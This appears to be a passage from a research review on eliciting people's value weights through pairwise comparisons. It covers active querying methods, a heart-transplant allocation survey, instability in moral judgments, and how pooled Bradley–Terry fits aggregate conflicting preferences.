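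*Minimax regret* suits a program that only has to choose one option from a list. For each option, the program calculates the most the person could lose by taking it instead of the best option, over all the weights still possible. It recommends the option with the smallest worst loss. After the first two questions in the driver's table, the efficiency weight is between 0.5 and 0.75. The highway could then be worse than the city centre by at most 0.025, while the city centre could be worse than the highway by as much as 0.25. A natural next question compares the recommended option with the one that could beat it by the most. After the fourth answer, the highway is better for every remaining weight, so its worst loss is zero and a fifth question is unnecessary.

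The rule needs fewer questions only while the list of routes stays the same. If the city opens a new road, the program may have to ask more questions, whereas accurate weights would apply to the new road at once. To compare the rule with their own, Zilberstein and colleagues therefore adapt it to calculate regret over every possible profile of outcomes, so that a small regret implies accurate weights.

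A *cutting-plane* method extends halving to more values. It finds a central point in the region of remaining weights and asks about two options that would tie under those weights. Either answer removes a substantial part of the region. Zilberstein and colleagues use the *analytic centre*, a point away from all the region's walls, and choose two options that differ in the direction where the region appears longest. This works well in practice, but it has no guaranteed limit on the number of questions, and it can stall when the program needs high precision.

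*Sieving* does have such a limit. Its method uses profiles of outcomes whose squares sum to 1. Among these, the profile a person likes best has the same proportions as that person's weights, so finding it is the same task as finding the weights. The program starts with a long list of profiles, spaced closely enough for the precision it needs. In each round it draws a random sample and has the person sort it through pairwise comparisons. It then deletes from the full list every profile that, given the sorted order, must be no better than the sample's winner.

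The deletions need no further questions. If the weighted-sum model is right, someone who refuses to give up 0.2 on safety for 0.1 on comfort will also refuse to give up 0.4 for 0.2. Each round deletes at least half the list on average. The expected number of questions grows roughly with the square of *d* log(1/*ε*), well above the theoretical minimum, but the program is sure to finish.

Zilberstein and colleagues combine the two methods. They ask up to 30 cutting-plane questions, delete every profile that the answers have ruled out, and sieve the rest. They tested this on 20 random sets of weights for six values, with a limit of 250 questions. Random questions never narrowed the weights to the required precision within the limit. Sieving alone needed more than 100 questions at high precision, and cutting planes alone needed up to about 50. The combination needed fewer than either, and fewer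 than minimax regret. It needed about as many as Ge and colleagues' binary search, which uses close to the theoretical minimum, but had 30% less error when the simulated answers contained mistakes.

Those mistakes were mild because the simulated users erred only on close pairs. If a method rules out weights permanently, a single careless answer can make it rule out the true ones. This is one of several ways active querying fails with real people.

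### Asking several questions at once

Choosing a question takes computing time. In one test with the robot arm, people waited about 45 seconds for each new question, and several complained. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) reduces the waiting by choosing questions in batches of ten. The program updates its distribution only after all ten answers, so it needs more answers in total but less time between them.

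The ten individually best questions often make a poor batch because they tend to be nearly identical. If the most useful pair has its point of indifference at 0.5, the next two may have theirs at 0.499 and 0.501. Bıyık and Sadigh first pick the 200 best candidates and then choose a varied batch from them. One method sorts the candidates into ten clusters and takes the most central question from each. Another repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the less useful one until ten remain.

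They prove that this second method, like taking the ten best, keeps a guarantee on the volume removed. But it may take up to ten times as many questions as choosing one at a time, in the worst case where nine of the ten questions in each batch contribute nothing. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) switch from volume removal to information gain and choose batches with a *determinantal point process*, which draws random sets in which similar items rarely appear together.

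Batches also let several people answer questions in parallel, which is useful for research on values. This works best when their priorities are similar, because the program uses all the answers to estimate one set of weights. An ordinary questionnaire is the extreme case, with all the questions chosen in a single batch before anybody has answered.

### Telling people what to look at

A program can also ask fewer questions if it first learns from a demonstration. In the simulations of Bıyık and colleagues, ten questions after a single demonstration did as well as 20 to 35 questions without one, depending on the task. But three demonstrations did worse than one on the simulated robot arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give and poor ones can lead the program to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

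Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, try to prevent this. A person who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may keep it well away from the laptop but ignore how close it gets to people. An earlier method by Merker's group detects which features the demonstrations neglected. The new program keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about people, and assumes that irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, have weights near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about people, so choosing pairs by information gain yields trajectories that differ in how close the mug gets to them. The program also names what is still uncertain and prompts the person to focus on it when comparing the two trajectories.

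In simulation, the corrected starting point alone improved the learned behaviour by 13% over standard active querying after five questions, and by 11% after ten. Twelve people then tried both ideas, separately and together. Each significantly improved what the robot learned, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. People also found the questions easier when they knew what to look for. However, the researchers had told the program which feature was neglected, so this test did not include errors in detecting it.

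The instruction has a drawback for learning value priorities, because it turns an overall comparison into something close to a single-value comparison, which doesn't show how much the distance to people matters compared with the laptop. One participant reported being unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the explanations helped at first, but performance then declined as the program collected no evidence about the balance between features. Merker and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, widening the instruction as the program becomes less uncertain. The corrected starting point avoids this problem because people still weigh everything when they answer.

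### Weighing the results of heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues used their combined method to learn how people weigh the results of the US heart transplant system. Each question showed two sets of results for the whole system, each described by six outcomes. People could pick either one or answer "too close to call", and could explain their choice in writing. The table shows an example pair from the survey, the range the researchers used to score each outcome from 0 to 1, and the average weights they found.

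| Outcome | Range, worst to best | Option A | Option B | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 0.37 |
| One-year survival of listed patients who get no transplant | 50% to 100% | 53.5% | 67.4% | 0.28 |
| Listed patients who get a transplant within a year | 40% to 100% | 77.1% | 75.2% | 0.12 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 20% to 80% | 26.0% | 26.8% | 0.10 |
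| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 20% to 80% | 62.6% | 57.2% | 0.09 |
| Average distance a heart travels, in miles | 1,000 to 0 | 854 | 805 | 0.04 |

With the average weights, option B leads by about 0.08, almost entirely because of its higher survival rate on the waiting list, which means 692 fewer deaths a year. The weights apply to the full ranges, so one more year of life per heart counts for about as much as 4 percentage points of survival on the waiting list.

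The 26 participants needed 39.8 questions on average to reach a precision of 0.05, with a range of 17 to 74. That is a practical number for a survey, but another 22 people, nearly half of those who started, gave up after 8.3 questions on average, and the researchers left them out. If they gave up because they found the trade-offs hard or objectionable, the method is harder to use than these results suggest.

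The participants came from academic communities and 14 of them had doctorates, so their weights can't stand in for those of patients, doctors or the public. They also disagreed a good deal. The standard deviation of the weight on survival was 0.20, and that of the weight on hard-to-match patients was 0.16, which is more than that weight's average. Years of life gained had the highest average weight, but its lead of 0.09 over survival is less than twice the standard error (about 0.05 if the two weights vary independently). A larger sample could reverse the order of the top two values, and the next three are even closer together.

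To check the weights, the researchers asked each participant ten more randomly chosen questions. Participants' own weights exactly predicted 75.8% of their answers, or 80.0% excluding the 12 "too close to call" answers. Agreement rises to 91.2% if a prediction also counts as correct when the rejected option leads by at most 0.1. This allowance is generous, because under the average weights either choice in the example pair above would count as correct.

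They also tested whether a language model could do better, since it can pick up considerations that a weighted sum leaves out. They gave three models the earlier answers and explanations of the 13 participants who had written explanations, and had the models predict those participants' answers to the ten further questions. The weighted sum predicted 82.3% of these answers correctly. The language models predicted between 65% and 73% correctly on their own, and up to 79.2% when they were also given the learned weights. That best result was four answers out of 130 short of the weighted sum, and two of the three models were small (GPT-5.4 mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral). The test gives no reason to abandon the weighted sum, but it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

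### From weights to a transplant policy

The researchers then averaged the participants' weights and trained a program to allocate hearts so as to maximise the resulting score. They trained it on records from January to March 2019 and tested it in a simulation of the following nine months. They compared it with the current US rules, with a "greedy" policy that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most years of life, and with the best allocation possible with full knowledge of the future.

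| | Current rules | Greedy policy | Learned policy | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Rate for hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Rate for disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
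| Miles travelled | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Weighted score | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the hindsight score | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The learned policy beats the current rules on everything except distance, and reaches 0.95 of the best possible score, compared with 0.66 for the current rules. But these ratios depend on where each scale starts. If survival is counted from 80% instead of 50%, with each percentage point worth the same as before, the policies rank the same but 0.66 becomes 0.47 and 0.95 becomes 0.92. The share of the gap between the current rules and the hindsight optimum that a policy closes doesn't depend on the starting points. The learned policy closes 84% of this gap and the greedy policy closes 77%.

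The greedy policy uses none of the survey's weights, so most of the improvement did not require 40 careful questions per person. About nine tenths of the learned policy's gain over the current rules comes from years of life, which a statistical model estimated because nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a different heart. The survey mainly contributes the difference between the last two policies that could actually run, which is more transplants for disadvantaged communities and hard-to-match patients, with a very small loss in years of life. Survival on the waiting list has the second-largest weight but hardly affects the comparison, since no two policies differ on it by more than 0.3 percentage points.

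### Comparing outcomes or comparing decisions

Freedman and colleagues asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. US transplant authorities instead ask people to compare attributes for a new points-based system, which already ranks lung patients and may soon rank heart patients. Following the analytic hierarchy process, they show people two attributes of a candidate, such as blood type and distance, and ask which is more important for setting priorities, all else being equal.

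Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions mix up means and ends. Suppose someone wants donor hearts to add as many years of life as possible, and chooses the sicker of two patients, thinking that patient has more to gain. A very sick patient may live only a short time after the operation, so the choice may work against the person's aim. The program still records it as evidence that the person values treating the sickest first. Zilberstein and colleagues would rather ask people what the system should achieve, then use optimisation to find the rules that achieve it. Outcome weights can also be used to choose a whole policy, whereas Freedman and colleagues used their patient scores only to break ties.

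There is also a good case for the older practice of comparing patients. People may care about how a system treats individuals as well as about its totals. Two policies could produce the same six outcome figures while one turned away heavy drinkers, and someone who objected to that could not express the objection by comparing outcomes. A points system with published weights is easier to explain to a rejected patient than a neural network trained to maximise a score. Comparing patients is also a more direct way to learn how to break ties between them.

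Outcome questions also require people to imagine results that may never occur. The example pair has waiting-list survival rates of 53.5% and 67.4%, while every policy in the simulation had a rate of about 87%. The researchers used a wide range so that the weights would still apply if medicine or the supply of hearts changed. But this assumes that a percentage point is worth the same at 55% as at 87%, and the ten extra questions can't test this specifically at 87% because they also came from the full range.

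Experts wrote the current heart rules as a list of 68 priority tiers rather than deriving them from a survey about patients, so the difference between 0.66 and 0.95 does not settle the dispute. A direct test would ask the same people to compare pairs of patients and pairs of outcomes, then derive one policy from each set of answers and ask them which policy they would rather live under.

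## Unstable answers and judgments that a weighted sum does not fit

Active querying needs fewer questions because it relies on earlier answers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) set out the conditions for doing so in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. The person's priorities must stay the same throughout and must not depend on the order of the questions. The model, usually a weighted sum, must be able to represent how the person judges, and the answers must not be too noisy.

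Moral judgments may break each condition. People often work out what they care about while making an unfamiliar kind of choice, so their later answers may differ from their first ones. Moral considerations also may not add up, since the weight of one feature of an act can depend on its other features, as the philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in 1988 in work that Keswani and colleagues cite. People also answer the same hard question differently on different days. Choices between phone contracts can have all these problems too, but mistakes about who should get a kidney do more harm.

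### How one early answer steers the rest

The driver from the previous section has an efficiency weight of 2/3, and the program searches for it by halving the range. Suppose the driver is distracted during the first question and chooses the greener route by mistake. The table compares halving with a Bayesian program that assumes one answer in ten is wrong and sets each question at the middle of its current probability distribution.

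| Question | Halving asks at | Bayesian program asks at | Driver takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | greener (by mistake) |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.28 | faster |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.40 | faster |
| 4 | 0.4375 | 0.47 | faster |
| 5 | 0.46875 | 0.57 | faster |

After the mistake, the halving program never tests a weight above 0.5 again. The driver answers the next four questions correctly, and the program narrows the weight to between 0.47 and 0.5, which puts sustainability first. Further questions only push the estimate closer to 0.5. Random questions would eventually test a weight between 0.5 and 0.67, where a correct answer contradicts the first answer. The Bayesian program still gives the upper half a 10% chance after the mistake. Three correct answers raise this to 58%, and its fifth question tests a weight above 0.5 again.

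A change of mind is harder for the program to correct for than a mistaken answer, because every earlier answer supports the old weights. If someone's priorities change after 30 questions, the program has 30 accurate answers about priorities the person no longer holds. It has also been choosing questions to refine the old weights, and those questions may be poor for finding the new ones.

### Active querying against random questions

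Keswani and colleagues tested this with simulated people who had random weights on 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 questions. One active method chose the pair closest to a tie under the current weight estimates, and the other chose pairs by information gain. The researchers fitted a weighted sum to the answers and checked how many of 1,000 new comparisons it predicted correctly, averaging over 50 simulated people. When all the conditions held, both active methods led to more accurate predictions than random questions did. The table shows the results when one condition failed.

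| What goes wrong | Active methods compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Priorities change early, 5 features | information gain usually moves ahead again within 10 to 20 answers; nearest-tie takes longer |
| Priorities change after 20 or 30 answers, 10 features | often no better, sometimes worse, up to question 50 |
| The person follows a small decision tree | equal or worse with few features; information gain slightly ahead with many |
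| Some features interact | both ahead if the interactions are few |
| The person uses features that the program lacks | the lead shrinks as more features are missing |
| Random errors in comparing the totals | information gain ahead even with large errors; nearest-tie only with small ones |
| Weights vary randomly from one question to the next | about equal at almost every level of variation |

The last two rows differ in whether more extreme pairs get more reliable answers. If people only misjudge the totals, they answer reliably when the totals are far enough apart. If the weights themselves vary, larger differences between the options also magnify that variation, so the program can't avoid the noise by asking about more extreme pairs.

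The changes of mind in these tests were mostly drastic. Some simulated people dropped every feature but one, and others replaced all their weights at once. In a milder version, simulated people narrowed their judgment to their four most important features, or started with four and expanded to all of them. Both active methods recovered well in this version and did better than random questions. Information gain therefore seems safe to use when judgments are moderately unstable, but whether it is safe in practice depends on how unstable real people's judgments are.

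### How often people change their answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in ten sessions of 60 questions each over two weeks. The same six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with sides switched and features reordered to make them harder to recognise. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed answers from the 19 and 52, respectively, who gave at least 300.

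On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time. On the three disputed pairs in the larger study, they did so 12% to 14% of the time. Choosing at random would give a rate close to 50%, the maximum. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

Haste doesn't seem to explain this. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one of the pairs. The number of features on which the patients differed explained little. The best predictor of stability was the gap between the two patients' totals, calculated with weights fitted to each person's answers. On the disputed pairs, the correlation between this gap and stability was 0.43. Bradley–Terry predicts this pattern, so changed answers to close pairs don't count against the model. But the nearest-tie method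 selects these close pairs, where people's answers are least reliable.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of two different people on about 74%. Some of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session. To measure how much, the researchers ran the same test on a simulated person who followed a fixed lexicographic rule, and found 88% agreement. They take the gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that people changed how they decided. However, the simulated person never made a mistake, so ordinary errors by people with fixed priorities could explain part of the gap.

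Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study with eight patient features and up to five sessions. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average they changed 6% to 20% of their answers, depending on the pair, and the rate was higher when more features conflicted. People whose choices depended on more features also gave less stable answers.

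### How people say they decide

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the US public, who explained their reasoning as they chose between kidney patients. Half of them used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. Three considered whether a patient had dependants but not how many, and one of them said the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Four counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average. A different briefing might therefore have produced different weights.

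Some features mattered only in certain cases. Two people counted dependants only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave waiting time more weight in one comparison than in another because the patients in the first were more alike in other respects. Others added up points for each patient, which is close to a weighted sum. When the interviewers described five strategies, most people rated assigning and adding weights as a good match for their own, though they couldn't give precise numbers. The interviews therefore don't show that weighted sums are wrong for everyone. People's explanations may also differ from what drove their choices.

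One participant put years of life gained first and considered dependants only if the years were close. This is a lexicographic rule with a tolerance, and it can produce a cycle. Suppose "close" means within five years. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependants, patient B would gain 16 and has one, and patient C would gain 12 and has two. The participant would choose B over A and C over B because of the dependants, but A over C because a gap of eight years is not close. No model that gives each patient a single score can reproduce these choices.

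### A threshold and the weights fitted to it

A threshold on one feature causes a different problem. Suppose someone treats having any dependants as worth 10 years of life and ignores how many there are. This person faces two pairs:

| Pair | Patient with more dependants | Patient with more years | The person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or none | 1 dependant, 10 years | no dependants, 15 years | the patient with 1 dependant (20 against 15) |
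| Two or one | 2 dependants, 10 years | 1 dependant, 15 years | the patient with 1 dependant (25 against 20) |

In both pairs, one patient has one more dependant but five fewer years than the other. A comparison of weighted sums depends only on those differences, so it must rank the patient with more dependants higher in both pairs or in neither. No weights fit both answers, although the person follows a simple rule perfectly.

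Adding Bradley–Terry errors to the person's answers shows what a program would report. In this example, every five years of life gained adds 1 to a patient's score, and having one or more dependants adds 2. The person then picks the patient with more dependants 73% of the time in the one-or-none pair and 27% of the time in the two-or-one pair. Questions about patients who differ only by five years give the correct weight for years, but the fitted weight for dependants varies with how often the survey uses each of the other two pairs. The last column compares the full range of each attribute, assuming that patients have up to three dependants and differ by at most 15 years of life gained.

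| One-or-none pairs as a share of the two | Fitted worth of each dependant | Three dependants against none | Which feature comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.8 years | 23.5 years | dependants |
| 50% | 5.0 years | 15 years | tie |
| 20% | 2.2 years | 6.5 years | years of life |
| The person's actual rule | 10 years for the first, 0 for the others | 10 years | years of life |

The same person can therefore appear to put either feature first, even with unlimited answers. In the even split, the fitted model also gives each option in both pairs a 50% chance of being chosen, which a researcher could mistake for indifference or carelessness.

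A weighted sum would fit exactly if the score recorded whether the patient has dependants instead of how many. The mistake was therefore in the alignment scores, not in adding them up. Recoding one feature isn't enough when its importance depends on another, for example when dependants matter only if the patient is young.

### Richer models and their cost in questions

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, learn how each person transforms each feature. Their model fits each feature with a curve that only rises or only falls, adds up the results and applies a choice rule such as Bradley–Terry. A flat curve means the person ignores the feature, and a sudden step means they apply a threshold. One feature can also change the curves of the others.

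They tested it on people from Boerstler and colleagues' two studies and on five simulated people who used rules like those in the interviews. One simulated person gave one point each for more years of life gained, having any dependants, and waiting more than six years, with random noise added to the difference in points. The table shows the share of held-out choices that each kind of model predicted correctly.

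| | Smaller study (15 people) | Larger study (40 people) | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Random forest (many trees combined) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Learned curves | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The curves predicted four percentage points better than a weighted sum for the simulated people, who were known to use thresholds, but at most one point better for real people. So a weighted sum can predict well without describing how people reason, as it may also have done in the heart-transplant study. Another possible explanation for the small gain is that most real participants weigh features almost linearly. In the smaller study, each feature also had only three levels, which limited how inaccurate a straight line could be.

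The curves are most useful for showing how someone decides. For one participant, they showed that having one dependant rather than none made a large difference, that a second dependant added much less, and that life gained mattered only for patients without dependants. The weighted sum showed only that dependants and alcohol mattered most and past crimes hardly at all. It was almost as accurate for this person, at 76% against 78% for the curves. For reporting value priorities, the detail it leaves out matters more than the two-point difference in accuracy.

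Such detail requires more answers. The larger study had five features with between four and six levels each. A weighted sum of these features needs 5 numbers, while a model with a separate step between every two neighbouring levels needs 20. If the number of dependants, which had four levels, can change the curves of the other four features, the total rises to 71, more than the 60 questions in a session. Requiring every curve to rise or fall steadily reduces the number of answers needed, and so does allowing only one feature to affect the others, as Cousins and colleagues did. A weighted sum of eight features needs 8 weights, plus another 28 if it includes an interaction for every pair.

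Decision trees express rules such as "if the patient has dependants, ignore life gained", but they did worst in both studies of real people. A tree needs many branches to approximate a gradual trade-off, and each branch leaves fewer answers from which to learn the next. In the interview study, Keswani and colleagues suggest combining explicit rules with a weighted sum for cases the rules don't settle. An active querying program can start with a broad class of models and penalise complexity, but it then has to find questions that distinguish between kinds of rule as well as weights.

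Even these models can't represent a priority about the overall pattern of decisions. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) describes someone who wants two recipients to get nearly equal shares, with slightly more going to one of them. When asked about each decision separately, this person chooses the same recipient every time. A program that fits these answers gives that recipient everything, which is close to the worst outcome by the person's own standard. Comparisons of whole policies, like those in the heart-transplant study, could reveal such a priority.

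### People who cannot decide

Some people change their answer because they never had a settled one. One interviewee chose a patient and then added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si went back to the 20 interview transcripts and found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of them.

They then simulated people who had to choose even when their values pulled almost equally in opposite directions, or when little was at stake. Some of these people fell back on the most important value that clearly separated the options. The program, which was designed for ordinary Bradley–Terry answers, overestimated the top value's weight in 38 of 40 simulations, and by 0.13 on average, with all weights summing to 1. Decisions based on the fitted weights were usually still good, losing 1.1% of the available range in value on average, but the worst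 possible decision lost 17%. The losses were larger when the simulated people favoured patients similar to themselves when torn, at 2.6% on average and 39% at worst.

Allowing "I can't decide" as an answer avoided this distortion and reduced the number of questions needed. In one setting with a moderate amount of indecision, the combined error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. With forced choices it was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even when the choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. An undecided answer is informative because it shows that the two options are nearly tied for that person, while a choice only rules out the weights on one side of the tie. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, but real people might also use the option to avoid thinking.

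### Error or learning?

Active querying doesn't repeat a question just to check whether the answer has changed, so a researcher has to plan the repeats. To test whether answers were stable, Boerstler and colleagues repeated six pairs, which took up a tenth of each session in the smaller study and a fifth in the larger one, where each pair appeared twice per session. But the usual stability score doesn't show why answers changed. Someone who chooses patient A five times and then patient B five times scores 50%, and so does someone who alternates. The first pattern suggests a change of mind, whereas the second suggests indifference or noise.

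In the 404-person study, Keswani and colleagues divided people by the stability of their answers and of the models fitted to each session. The 147 people who were stable on both measures relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, and so did another 49 whose answers were stable but whose models were not. They may have worked out what mattered to them or grown tired and stopped reading the other features, and their choices alone fit both explanations.

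The 153 people who were unstable on both measures seemed to keep revising their weights. Some of the evidence for this is weak, because the researchers added up the changes between consecutive sessions. That total could only rise, and random errors would also have raised it. The stronger evidence is that models trained on one session predicted these people's later answers less and less accurately, a significant trend for three of the four training sessions. Constant noise would make predictions equally poor however far apart the sessions were, so the growing error suggests that priorities changed, unless people were becoming more careless.

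The right remedy depends on which of these happened. If people are learning what they value, a program should give more weight to recent answers or drop the earliest ones. If they are tiring, their later answers are the worst, so the program should give more weight to the earlier answers or drop the latest ones. If the changes are only noise, it should use all the answers equally. Keswani and colleagues conclude that an individual's choices alone often can't reveal the cause, and recommend asking people for their reasons. In the interviews, one person first said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then began to count them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. A record of choices would show only that the weight on working hours had gone up.

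## Comparisons from people whose priorities differ

Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person, but many studies fit one model to everyone's pooled answers, as Freedman and colleagues did with 289 people's choices between kidney patients. Pooling is harmless if people share the same priorities and differ only in their mistakes. If their priorities differ, the fit still produces one ranking, in which conflicting priorities are combined by a voting rule that nobody chose.

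Suppose 60% of people rank three options *x*, *y*, *z*, the other 40% rank them *y*, *z*, *x*, and nobody makes mistakes. The table shows how often each option wins.

| | Against *x* | Against *y* | Against *z* | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| *y* | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| *z* | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers *x* to *y*, and a majority prefers *x* to *z*, yet a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these answers ranks *y* first. If researchers ask about the three pairs equally often, the model predicts that 58% of people choose *y* over *x*, but only 40% do.

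The reason is that the best fit makes each option's expected number of wins equal its actual number. When all options face the same field, a higher score always means more expected wins, so the option with the highest average win rate must get the highest score. Voting theorists call this average the *Borda count*, after the 18th-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. (In an election, each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below. Here *x* averages 1.2 points and *y* 1.4, exactly twice their win rates.)

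Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by Borda count when pairs are drawn uniformly at random from all possible pairs, the number of answers is unlimited, and each option can take any score.

The condition on the pairs matters a good deal. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version, in which researchers draw some options more often than others. The fit then ranks options by their win rate against an opponent drawn in the same uneven way. In the example, *y* comes first only if *z* makes up more than a fifth of the options drawn. Everybody prefers *y* to *z*, but how often researchers draw *z* decides whether *x* or *y* comes first. Near-duplicates have a similar effect. With four almost identical versions of *x* on the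 list, *x* comes first.

The best-fitting order can often differ from the Borda count. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used comparisons of possible outcomes of a simulated robot's push, and drew some outcomes more often than others. The two orders differed in 107 of 153 conditions.

Some developers first replace the answers to each pair with the majority's answer, which looks like data cleaning. This changes the winner to *x*, because the fit then ranks options by the number of majority contests they win, which is the *Copeland rule*.

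### Is the Borda count a good rule?

One argument for *y* is that everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank *x* last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over ones with a narrow majority, and that critics think this rewards blandness.

However, it does not measure how much anyone gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises mostly well-off students on college admissions. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users each lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20% each gain 10. Mentioning it benefits users by 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the answers go against mentioning it.

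Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons like these. The fit does recover it if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option, but this condition clearly fails for the grant. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences lets the most extreme people decide.

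People can also gain by lying. If slightly more than a third of *x*'s supporters claimed to prefer *z* to *y*, *y*'s average win rate would fall below 60% and *x* would win.

When each option has its own score, as it has so far, an option that everybody prefers to another always ranks above it. This can fail when a program fits value weights instead. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a pooled fit of a weighted sum can reverse a unanimous preference. All the comparisons help determine the same few weights, so frequent pairs and pairs with large differences can dominate the fit, and the resulting weights may get a less influential pair wrong. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that a suitable reweighting of the comparisons restores agreement with unanimous preferences.

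Pooling comparisons causes problems even when they conflict because raters were given different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public collection of comparisons between chatbot replies, in which raters had judged half the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. Both halves are single-value comparisons, but a pooled fit treats them as overall comparisons. The researchers then tested the fitted models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. The model fitted to both halves scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25% of prompts, compared with 4% for a model fitted to harmlessness alone and 52% for helpfulness alone.

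Their alternative gives each reply a range of scores instead of one. In one version, the replies accounted for 77% to 89% of the variation in scores when all the raters had the same instructions, but only 53% when the instructions were mixed. A wide range is therefore a sign that something is making the answers differ, though it doesn't show what. Judging each reply by the low end of its range cut the 25% to 20% in that version and to 13% in another.

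### Averaging people's weights

Another approach fits weights to each person separately and then averages them. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) did this with answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The data covered 1.3 million people and 18.3 million comparisons, or about 14 per person. The heart-transplant researchers also averaged their participants' weights before training a policy.

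If one person has weights of 0.9 on efficiency and 0.1 on sustainability, and another has 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 and 0.5, which doesn't describe either person's priorities.

Averaging people's weights is easier to defend as a way to make a joint decision. An option's total under the average weights equals the average of its totals under each person's own weights. Averaging therefore picks the option that satisfies people most on average, provided that a point means the same to everyone. If everyone prefers one option to another, the average weights also rank it higher, whereas a pooled fit can reverse that order. Averaging also counts everyone equally, however many questions they answered.

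Suppose these two people must share one of three plans:

| Plan | Efficiency | Sustainability | First person's total | Second person's total | Total with average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Green | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The average weights choose the compromise, which both people rank second and might well agree on. But if the compromise scored 0.4 on each value, the average weights would rank it last, and adding a third person who shared either one's priorities would decide which option was chosen. When the two people can take separate routes, averaging leaves each of them 0.3 worse off and benefits neither.

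The average can also underrepresent minorities. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) study two groups whose members share the same preferences within each group, and find that the smaller group's share of won disputes is lower than its share of the population. The shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. For instance, if 80% of people have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, 20% have weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and the differences between options point in every direction equally often, the minority wins about 17% of disputes. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 against 0.4 and 0.6, it would win almost exactly 20%.

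That assumes both groups answer honestly. If each instead reports whatever weights serve it best, there may be no pair of reports that neither group would want to change. If such a stable pair exists, the majority wins every dispute.

### Several value systems over one grounding

If the aim is to describe people rather than decide for them, a program can learn several sets of weights and which set fits each person. This requires knowing which answers came from the same person. Suppose two questions each set efficiency against sustainability, and the answers to each split evenly. Everyone may be indifferent, or half the population may care strongly about efficiency and the other half about sustainability. Both populations produce the same data if each person answers only one question. If everyone answers both, indifferent people favour the same value twice only half the time, whereas committed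 people nearly always do.

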